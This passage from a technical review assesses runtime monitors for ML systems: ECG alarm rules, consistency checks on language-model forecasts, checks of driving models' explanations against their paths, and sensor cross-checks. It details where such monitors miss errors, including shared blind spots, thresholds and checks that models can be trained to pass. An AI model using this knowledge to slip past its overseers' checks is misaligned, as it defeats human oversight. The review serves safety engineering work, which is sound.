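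Episodes below the limit are also common in some patients. *Second look Holter ECG in neurorehabilitation* examined stroke patients whose first tests had shown no fibrillation. About 23 percent had irregular rhythms, including 3.6 percent with episodes of 10 to 30 seconds and 12.9 percent with episodes under 10 seconds. Roughly seven in ten of the affected patients were below the limit. If a network correctly marked every such episode, the check would raise an alarm for most of the affected patients. The perfect result on 50 alarms may not carry over to a stroke ward.

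Doctors disagree about how much short episodes matter. STROKESTOP, a Swedish screening study, used two episodes of 10 to 29 seconds as a reason to prescribe blood thinners, but the *2021 ISHNE/HRS/EHRA/APHRS collaborative statement on mHealth in Arrhythmia Management*, issued jointly by heart-rhythm societies, reports that very short episodes were not associated with adverse outcomes. A monitor can be used without settling this dispute, but its users need to know that when it raises an alarm, the network's output can fail the formal definition and still describe the recording correctly.

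Asking a cardiologist to review flagged recordings is therefore safe, but correcting the labels automatically is riskier. Kang and colleagues retrained their network on labels corrected by their flicker rule. If engineers did the same here and the corrections erased every short episode, the network would learn to miss short episodes. The alarms would then stop, and the network would appear to have improved.

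### Computing the answer again

A second calculation is most useful when a simple program can reach the answer by a different route. For example, if a model writes that a 60-kilogram patient should receive 5 milligrams of a drug per kilogram, for a total of 30 milligrams, a program can multiply the weight by the dose per kilogram and find that the total should be 300 milligrams.

A monitoring program can also roughly check forecasts against past data. Andrews and Sarkar gave the models each stock's returns over the last 60 days. Suppose the return fell in a certain range on 15 of those days, or 25 percent. This share has a standard error of 5.6 percentage points, so a forecast that gives the range a 45 percent probability is more than three standard errors away. Company news or another good reason may explain the difference, and the program can prompt the model for an explanation.

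Asking the same model again helps less. When Andrews and Sarkar asked GPT-OSS-120B each question five times, 95 percent of the answers were identical every time. Repetition can reveal random errors, but most of this model's inconsistency was not random. Fluri and colleagues also found that randomness explained less than a fifth of the strong violations in their rewording test.

Changing the wording is a tougher test than repeating the question. Fluri and colleagues examined a model that predicts whether a court case involves a human rights violation. They reworded the fact the model weighted most heavily, without changing its meaning. Half of the "no violation" predictions flipped, compared with 7 percent of the others.

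A different model may not provide an independent check, because it may have been trained on much the same text. Two language models trained on the same false claim from many websites can both repeat it. The small image classifiers tested by Gottschalk and colleagues shared most of their errors even when they were trained on separate images.

### Comparing a stated reason with a planned path

Some driving models write down their reasoning before they plan a path. A check can compare the two and flag an error if, for example, the text announces a lane change but the path stays in the lane. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) tested such a check on Alpamayo 1.5, an open NVIDIA model that can produce a new explanation and a new 6.4-second path ten times a second.

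The 150 explanations and their paths came from a simulator that recreates real drives. The annotators first judged the explanations without using the paths. An explanation counted as reliable if the camera images supported the facts it cited, the manoeuvre was safe, and the facts justified the manoeuvre. 100 explanations passed, and in 43 of the other 50, the images did not support a cited fact. For example, one explanation cited a vehicle ahead that was in the next lane. Explanations were reliable in 61 of 75 cases of keeping the lane, but in only 16 of 42 cases of changing lanes.

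Of the 100 reliable explanations, 26 did not match the path. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 matching paths. One annotator labelled most of the pairs alone. A second annotator checked ten of them and agreed on every consistency label, but the two agreed on only 14 of 18 in a separate set of hazardous scenes.

The researchers then compared several automatic monitors on the 100 pairs. The first translates the text and path into fixed labels such as "turn left". The others use a language model to judge whether the text and path match.

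| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels | 41% | 35% | 0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, path coordinates only | 55% | 69% | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, coordinates and lane data | 59% | 88% | 0.71 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, coordinates and lane data | 84% | 81% | 0.82 |

Lane data from a map helped because a curve in the road can look like a manoeuvre. In one example, the explanation described a small move to the left to avoid a rubbish bin, and the car did move left within its lane, from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it. But because the road curved right, the path ended 6.6 metres to the right of the car's initial direction, which seemed to contradict the explanation. A small model (Qwen3.5-4B) with lane data did better than a much larger one without it.

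The figures for the best monitor are uncertain because there were only 26 mismatches. Its precision could be from 65 to 94 percent. It wrongly flagged 4 of the 74 matching pairs, or 5.4 percent. At ten plans a second, that rate would produce a false alarm about every two seconds.

One remedy is to wait for several alarms. Yu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3.5-4B on 92 pairs for which they had the four preceding plans, 25 of them mismatches. The counts below follow from their precision and recall figures:

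| Alarm rule | Mismatches caught (of 25) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Current plan flagged | 22 | 16 |
| Two plans in a row flagged | 15 | 2 |
| Three plans in a row flagged | 11 | 2 |
| At least three of the last five flagged | 17 | 19 |

Requiring two alarms in a row removed nearly all the false alarms but also lost seven detections. Requiring three in a row only lost more detections. The vote over five plans was worse than no pooling, probably because it can still raise an alarm after the model has corrected its plan.

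Two obstacles remain before a car could use the monitor. First, Qwen3.5-4B took about 30 seconds to judge a plan that the car replaces after a tenth of a second. Jev 1.14 took only a tenth of a second, but its precision was just 51 percent. Second, people had removed the unreliable explanations beforehand, which nobody does in a moving car. The removed explanations accompanied eight of the 17 unsafe paths among all 150 pairs.

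### Checkers that learn what is normal

When nobody can write down a rule, a second network can learn one from examples. In a doctoral research plan, *Real-Time Explainable Plausibility Verification for DNN-based Automotive Perception*, Keser (2023) proposes checking detections against concepts that people understand, which for a car might be wheels, windows and a number plate. One candidate for the checker is a concept bottleneck model, which identifies such concepts in its input and bases its decision on them alone. If the checker finds none of the expected concepts in the box, the detection is probably false, and the monitor can report the missing concepts as the reason for the alarm.

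The method depends on visible concepts, so a car mostly hidden behind a van may fail the check. Reducing an image to a few concepts can also discard important details. The check runs only on detections, so it can find ghost objects but not pedestrians the detector missed. Keser therefore wants to build the checker into the detector in a second stage, which could reduce misses but would make the two less independent. A third stage would add new evidence by comparing views from several positions. The plan contains no measurements.

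A learned checker can miss the same objects as the detector if both learned from the same images or from labels with the same omissions, or if both receive the same image obscured by glare. Suppose 70 of a detector's 100 errors involve ordinary objects and 30 involve objects absent from both training sets, such as overturned lorries. If the checker catches 90 percent of the ordinary errors and 10 percent of the rest, its coverage is 66 percent. If engineers then improve the detector until only 14 ordinary errors remain, the same checker catches about 16 of 44 errors, or 35 percent. Its coverage falls because ordinary errors, which it catches most often, now make up a smaller share of the total.

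Other learned checkers examine the input instead of the output. Yu and colleagues tested SelfOracle, which uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. After training on normal drives, the autoencoder should reconstruct familiar scenes well and strange ones badly, so a large reconstruction error triggers an alarm. They trained the autoencoder on about 126,000 images and set the error threshold so that about 5 percent of normal images would trigger an alarm.

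One version flagged three of the nine unsafe paths in the main test and 16 of the 91 safe ones. Another flagged none of the unsafe paths and three safe ones. On 15 further unsafe paths from hazardous scenes, the first version flagged one and the second flagged two. These numbers are small, but the poor result makes sense because a car can plan to drive into the kerb on an ordinary street, where the camera image will look normal. The Embedding Temporal Logic monitor at least lets an engineer specify which condition matters, although it too relies on a trained network to interpret the scene.

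### Training a model to be consistent

Making a model more consistent may not make it more accurate, even if consistent models tend to be more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini. Their software generated the opposite of each question, or a reworded version, and replaced the model's answer with a compromise between the two forecasts. The model became more consistent under the rule they used, but not reliably under other rules, and its forecasts did not reliably become more accurate.

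The bill example shows why the benefit is so limited. The closest consistent forecasts to 70 percent for passing and 50 percent for failing are 60 and 40 percent. This change lowers the average squared error of the two forecasts by 0.01 whether or not the bill passes. But if the bill passes, the squared error of the forecast for passing rises from 0.09 to 0.16.

Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, had more success by also using the model's reasons. GPT-5.1 searched the web and answered a group of related questions, and a smaller model then read all the answers and reasons together and revised the probabilities. The researchers had trained this smaller model for both accuracy and consistency. The table compares it with other methods, relative to the original forecasts:

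| Method | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of sum rules |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasons | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Closest consistent probabilities | −2.8% | −100% |
| Language model without this training | +4.0% | −100% |

The last row is the clearest evidence in these studies that consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate. The untrained model removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate, so a monitor that checked only consistency would have given it a perfect score. The trained model's improvement shrank from 9.3 to 2.7 percent when it could not read the reasons. Most of the benefit therefore came from evidence about the events, which the rules of probability do not supply.

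*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a study in which training a model on the actual outcomes of its forecasts reduced contradictions, even though the researchers had not trained it for consistency. In that case, contradictions are a by-product of poor forecasting, and a drop in them is evidence of progress. If a company trains the model directly to pass the checks, the same drop is much weaker evidence, so the company should keep some checks out of training. Paleka and colleagues suggest going further by using an opponent that searches for questions the model is likely to answer inconsistently.

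The same caution applies to driving models. Yu and colleagues say that NVIDIA trained an earlier Alpamayo model to make its paths agree with its reasoning. They also cite a study of Alpamayo models in which this kind of further training often improved the paths, while the explanations stayed the same or got worse.

### Which outputs suit these checks

The case for these checks is strongest for groups of related forecasts. The 14 stock events depend on only three free numbers, because the probabilities of the four ranges must add up to 1. The other 11 answers are redundant, so they can be tested for consistency without labels or waiting for the outcome. A single forecast and its opposite provide only one redundant answer. Consistent answers can still be absurd. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent never contradicts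 itself.

For diagnoses, a professional rule can find erratic behaviour with little effort, and it found real errors when applied to the heart recordings. It is weak at catching consistent mistakes. For example, a 30-second rule would not flag a network that reports a normal rhythm throughout an hour of fibrillation.

Free text is the hardest output to check. A monitor can check that a patient's age matches the date of birth or that a total matches its parts, but an invented medical history with no internal contradictions will pass. The model may also repeat a falsehood it learned thoroughly, however the question is worded. The argument against extending these checks to free text is therefore convincing, unless the monitor can compare the text with a source document.

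Explanations of driving decisions are more promising because they refer to things that other instruments can measure. A monitor can compare an explanation with the path, which is physical, and with the map, which is independent of both. It can also use lidar or the map to test claims about the scene, such as a red light or a vehicle ahead. Testing these claims would address the most common fault in Alpamayo's explanations, which a comparison with the path cannot detect. If the model brakes for a vehicle that isn't there and cites that vehicle as the reason, the explanation still matches the path.

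## Errors that pass every check

Combining checks catches many errors that a single check would miss. For example, lidar can expose a ghost vehicle even when a driving model's path and explanation both treat it as real. Some errors can still pass every check because, as Buerkle and colleagues acknowledge, a monitor simpler than the perception system can detect only some of that system's errors.

### Which checks detect which errors

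The table shows the results for four kinds of check. The letters mark the type of evidence: D for derivation from the check's equations or rules, I for error injection, and R for real recordings.

| Error class | Motion and track rules | Lidar points | Geometry of one camera | Stored map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transient position error | Above 0.4 m (I) | Above 0.4–0.7 m (I) | Above about 3 m at 30 m (D) | Above threshold (D) |
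| Persistent position error | Not detected (D, I) | Above 0.4–0.7 m, if reported too far away (I) | Above about 3 m at 30 m (D) | Above threshold (D) |
| Transient speed error | Above 2 m/s (D, I) | Not detected (D) | Not detected (D) | Not detected (D) |
| Persistent speed error | Above 6 m/s (D, I) | Not detected (D) | Not detected (D) | Not detected (D) |
| Object missing for a few frames | Detected (R) | Above a minimum height (D, R) | Not detected (D) | Not detected (D) |
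| Object never reported | Not detected (D) | Above a minimum height (D, R) | Not detected (D) | Detected only if mapped (R) |
| Steady ghost object | Not detected (D) | Detected on empty ground (D) | Above threshold (D) | Above threshold (D) |
| Class that keeps changing | Detected (R) | Not detected (D) | Above threshold (D) | Not detected (D) |
| Class that is wrong but constant | Not detected (D) | Not detected (D) | Above threshold (D) | Not detected (D) |

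Ghost objects and misclassified objects reach the camera threshold when their size no longer fits their class, and the map threshold when their position is impossible, such as inside a building.

Only five of the 36 cells are based on real recordings, and none of those five gives the share of a working detector's errors that the check caught. The "not detected" cells are more reliable because most follow directly from what the check measures.

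### The errors that remain

Some errors pass because they are below every check's threshold. Suppose a car is about to overtake a cyclist who is 1 metre from its planned path, but the object list always places him 0.6 metres too far to the side, so the car expects a gap of 1.6 metres. With half-metre grid cells, the lidar comparison reliably detects only offsets of about 0.7 metres or more, and the cyclist's motion looks normal because the offset is constant. Small errors can also add up. If the car ahead is 0.6 metres closer and 5 m/s slower than reported, the car behind will overestimate the gap by 10.6 metres after two seconds.

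Some monitors are designed to tolerate small errors. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a majority check that compares the outputs of several perception models and raises a flag only when they differ by more than a limit set in a hazard analysis.

Persistent errors that move with the object can be much larger. On a country road, a cyclist is 90 metres ahead, but the object list keeps placing him 20 metres too far away. His reported position changes normally, so the motion check passes. A lidar with a range of 75 metres doesn't reach him, and at that distance a 5-pixel tolerance lets the ground-plane check accept errors of up to 27 metres. The lidar can expose the offset once he is within range, but a car braking at 7 m/s² from 100 km/h needs 55 metres to stop, which leaves it about 0.7 seconds to react.

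The sensors can also agree on the same wrong answer. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) gives the example of stationary objects, which radar and lidar algorithms sometimes struggle to tell from the background. For instance, an unlit car might break down beside a crash barrier at night. The radar software could discard the car's echo along with the barrier's, the lidar software could treat the two as one structure, and the camera network could find nothing in the dark. All three detection lists would be empty, so every comparison between them would pass. The camera network's confidence wouldn't help either because, as Yatbaz and colleagues note, a missed object may leave no candidate detection to score. A check on the raw lidar points could still find the car, unless it discarded the car's points as part of the barrier.

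The checks in the table don't cover some attributes, such as a person's role or intentions. For example, a police officer standing in a junction may signal the car to stop while the traffic light behind her is green. The object list correctly records her size, position and lack of movement, but not that she is directing traffic. These measurements are all consistent with an ordinary pedestrian, so no check fails. Similarly, a man waiting at the kerb has the same position and speed whether or not he is about to cross, so the checks can't detect a wrong prediction until he moves.

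A check can miss an error when the reference it uses is also wrong. For example, a low branch might hit the roof rack that carries a vehicle's camera and lidar and turn it by 1 degree. If an oncoming car is 60 metres away, both sensors now place it about 1 metre to the side of its true position, so their outputs match. If the vehicle also uses this lidar to locate itself on the map, its estimated heading is off by 1 degree too. The two errors cancel, and the oncoming car appears in its correct lane on the map.

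*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (Possenti, Cianca and colleagues, 2026) lists calibration as one of five origins of sensor faults, alongside hardware, environment, software and combinations of these. Vibration and heat can shift a calibration gradually, without the jump that a motion check relies on detecting. The paper also describes a method that diagnoses the camera and lidar by assuming the radar has no faults. If the radar were the misaligned sensor, such a method could wrongly attribute the fault to the camera and lidar.

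Finally, an alarm can be correct but too late. A child runs into the road 15 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, and the detector misses her. Braking at 7.5 m/s², the car needs 12.9 metres to stop, so it has about 0.15 seconds before it must start braking. If the monitor waits for two time steps of 0.1 seconds before raising the alarm, the car hits her at about 11 km/h, rising to about 31 km/h if it waits for five. Engineers add such delays to filter out brief false readings, and *Safety integrity framework* points out that a faster car travels further during the delay. However, Antonante and colleagues report that their monitors gave enough notice to stop the car before an accident in realistic simulated scenarios.

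Deliberate interference can also produce errors that pass the checks, so coverage measured on accidental errors does not apply to deliberate ones. Zhou and colleagues found that sensor fusion alone does not guarantee robustness.

### Why miss rates do not multiply

If two checks each miss 10 percent of errors and their misses are independent, both miss 10 percent of 10 percent, or 1 percent. Now let both be blind to the same 5 percent of all errors. Each check's other misses are another 5 percent of all errors, spread over the remaining 95 percent, where its miss rate is 5/95, or 5.3 percent. If the misses there are independent, the two checks jointly miss

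0.05 + 0.95 × (0.05/0.95)² = 0.0526

or about 5.3 percent. Out of 1,000 errors, 53 pass both checks instead of 10. The general formula, with p for each check's miss rate and s for the shared blind spot, is

joint miss rate = s + (p − s)² / (1 − s)

The next table shows how little a third check adds if it misses the same kinds of errors as the first two. Each check in the table misses 10 percent of errors on its own.

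| Shared blind spot | Two checks miss | Three checks miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 1% of errors | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 5% of errors | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 10% of errors | 10% | 10% |

Improving the individual checks doesn't help much either. If engineers reduce each check's miss rate from 10 to 7 percent without reducing the shared 5 percent, the rate at which two checks both miss an error falls only from 5.3 to 5.0 percent.

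In an experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues, all five networks in a group were wrong on the same input far more often than they would have been if their errors were independent. Five networks that read handwritten letters were each wrong about 9 percent of the time. With independent errors, all five would be wrong on about six letters in a million, but they were all wrong on about 4 percent. The networks that viewed digits from different angles were each wrong about a quarter of the time. With independent errors, all five would be wrong on about 0.1 percent of digits, but the measured rate was about 3 percent.

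### Estimating the shared part

Reliability engineers use common-cause analysis to look for shared blind spots. *The xSAP Safety Analysis Platform* (2015) describes this as evaluating events that may break the assumption that faults are independent. For example, debris from a burst aircraft engine can disable several components at once.

A simple way to put a number on such events is the beta factor, β. It is the share of a component's failures that affect every component in its group. If two components each fail with probability p, both fail with a probability of roughly

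β·p + ((1 − β)·p)²

In the example with two checks, half of each check's misses are in the shared blind spot, so β is 0.5. The formula gives 5.25 percent, almost the same as the exact result.

When joint failures are too rare to count, engineers estimate β from the design. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures*, did this for eight identical processors in the system that shuts down a nuclear reactor:

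1. They grouped the processors by what they have in common, such as software, manufacturer and location.
2. They scored each group on eight defences against shared failures, including diversity, separation and testing. Scores run from A (worst) to E (best).
3. They converted the scores into points with a weighting table, added the points, and divided the sum by a fixed number to get β.

For all eight processors, this gave 2,317/51,000 = 0.045 for hardware and 42,918/100,000 = 0.429 for software. About 43 percent of a processor's software failures would therefore affect all eight. Another 57 percent would affect the two processors in the same division, which leaves almost no software failures that affect only one.

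These values are structured judgements. Changing the software score for redundancy and diversity from A to E would lower β from 0.43 to 0.19. Bao and colleagues also had to adapt a method designed for hardware, and they call the result preliminary. The high software value seems reasonable for two copies of the same network, but a camera network and a lidar network would need their own weighting table.

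Researchers can make a more direct estimate for perception checks by taking labelled errors that the first check missed and counting how many the second check also missed. With the 5 percent blind spot, the second check would miss 53 percent of them instead of 10. About 1,000 labelled errors would provide 100 misses by the first check, enough to put the figure between roughly 43 and 62 percent. A small blind spot is much harder to find this way. If it covered only 0.1 percent of errors, the second check would miss 10.8 percent of the first check's misses, which 100 cases can't distinguish from 10 percent.

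Engineers also need to know what causes the shared part in order to reduce it. *Safety integrity framework* treats the driving scenario as a common cause. It estimates each sensor's performance separately for each scenario, such as one with stationary objects, and links the results in a Bayesian network. This separates the effects of known conditions, as calculating joint misses by distance does.

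Causes of sensor errors can be linked even when they look unrelated. In an illustrative example from *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025), one sensor is sensitive to occlusion and object size, and the other to traffic density and object distance. Dense traffic also hides objects, so a traffic jam could impair both sensors.

Testing conditions one at a time can miss a cause altogether. *Safety integrity framework* demonstrates this with artificial data on how far away a sensor detects a car that intrudes into the lane. The formula behind the data is

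distance = 3 + x₁ − 2·x₂ + 3·x₃ − 2·x₂·x₃ + noise

Here x₁ is the intruding car's sideways offset, x₂ is its orientation and x₃ is the speed of the sensor's own vehicle. Each is −1 for a low value and +1 for a high one. At low speed, the two terms containing x₂ cancel, so orientation has no effect. At high speed, they add up to −4·x₂. Researchers who start from low values and change one factor at a time will therefore conclude that orientation doesn't matter. In the example, 100 such trials missed the effect, while 96 trials spread over all combinations of four factors (these three and rain) found it.

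### Where the evidence agrees and clashes

Checks are weak on objects the sensors can barely detect, as injection tests, labelled data and crash reports all show. Occlusion limited the lidar comparison's recall, a learned monitor had to flag most frames to catch nearly all of those with a missed road user, and the Cruise car's own body hid the pedestrian from its lidar. Sensor statistics suggest another weakness, since the small networks that Gottschalk and colleagues tested shared nearly all of their most confident errors.

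The sources disagree about how dangerous wrong object classes are. Jha and colleagues' search for dangerous faults never selected the camera's own object class, but changing classes contributed to the fatal crash in Tempe. The findings may differ because the search predicted the effect of each fault one step ahead, whereas the errors in Tempe affected the predicted path for several seconds. For errors that act over several seconds, the crash report is more convincing than the search.

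Sensor statistics and labels can also conflict. For example, retraining a camera network on the lidar's detections can reduce disagreements between the two sensors but increase the number of objects that both miss. Labels reveal that increase only if the labellers marked the missed objects.

The evidence is thinnest for wrong calibration and combined faults. Possenti and colleagues point out that public datasets on adverse driving conditions cover mainly weather. They have released a toolkit with 94 routines that add faults to camera, lidar and radar recordings at four levels of severity and label every faulty frame. Researchers could use it to measure how many of these faults a monitor catches, but the paper presents only visual examples.

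### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy for a shared blind spot is a sensor that works on a different physical principle. In the example with the 5 percent blind spot, adding a third check that shares it lowers the joint miss rate only from 5.3 to 5.0 percent, even if that check misses just 10 percent of errors overall. Adding instead a check that misses 20 percent of errors, independently of the other two, lowers the rate to about 1.1 percent. The less accurate check is more useful because it can catch errors in the blind spot.

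Real sensors are unlikely to be fully independent. According to *Safety integrity framework*, using different sensor principles can often minimise shared causes but not eliminate them. In the experiment by Gottschalk and colleagues, different viewing angles reduced the average correlation between errors to 0.24, compared with 0.67 for the letter networks, although the two tasks also differed. Even so, emergency braking in the OpenPilot simulations prevented about five times as many accidents caused by distance errors when it used independent data as when it used the corrupted data.

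An additional sensor costs money, uses computing power and needs its own calibration. It also adds false alarms. If three checks each flag 1 percent of correct outputs independently, and any of them can trigger an alarm, the combined false alarm rate is almost 3 percent. Buerkle and colleagues write that the weakest channel in a diverse system often determines how the whole system behaves.

Active probing means looking again at places where a missed object would matter. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) presents a method that tests the vehicle's planner with hypothetical objects. If an object at some spot would change the planned action, a second detector examines that part of the image more closely. In one scene, the first detector had missed a car parked partly in the lane, with a person at its open boot. The second detector found the car, and the planner slowed down. In another, the second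 detector replaced one oversized box with separate boxes for the vehicles inside it, and the planner no longer braked hard unnecessarily.

These scenes show how probing can help, but not how often it does. Each extra look takes time, and the second scene needed two rounds. If glare has erased a pedestrian from an image, looking at that image again can't recover them, so probing with another sensor would be a stronger test.

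Cautious driving leaves more time to react to a late alarm. If the car in the earlier scene travels at 40 km/h instead of 50, it needs 8.2 metres to brake and stops before reaching the child even if the alarm comes after half a second. At that speed, a 10-kilometre journey takes 15 minutes instead of 12. Because the car can't respond to an error that nothing flags, it has to slow down wherever such errors are likely, for example beside parked cars or in fog. The passengers therefore lose time even when perception is working perfectly.

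A cautious response, such as braking, can also fail for the same reason as perception. *Safety integrity framework* describes a vehicle that brakes to a stop if its steering fails, and notes that a slippery road can impair both steering and braking. Similarly, snow can cover a sensor and lengthen the braking distance. On a road that limits deceleration to 3 m/s², a car that starts braking after 0.2 seconds can be travelling at no more than about 32 km/h if it is to stop within 15 metres.
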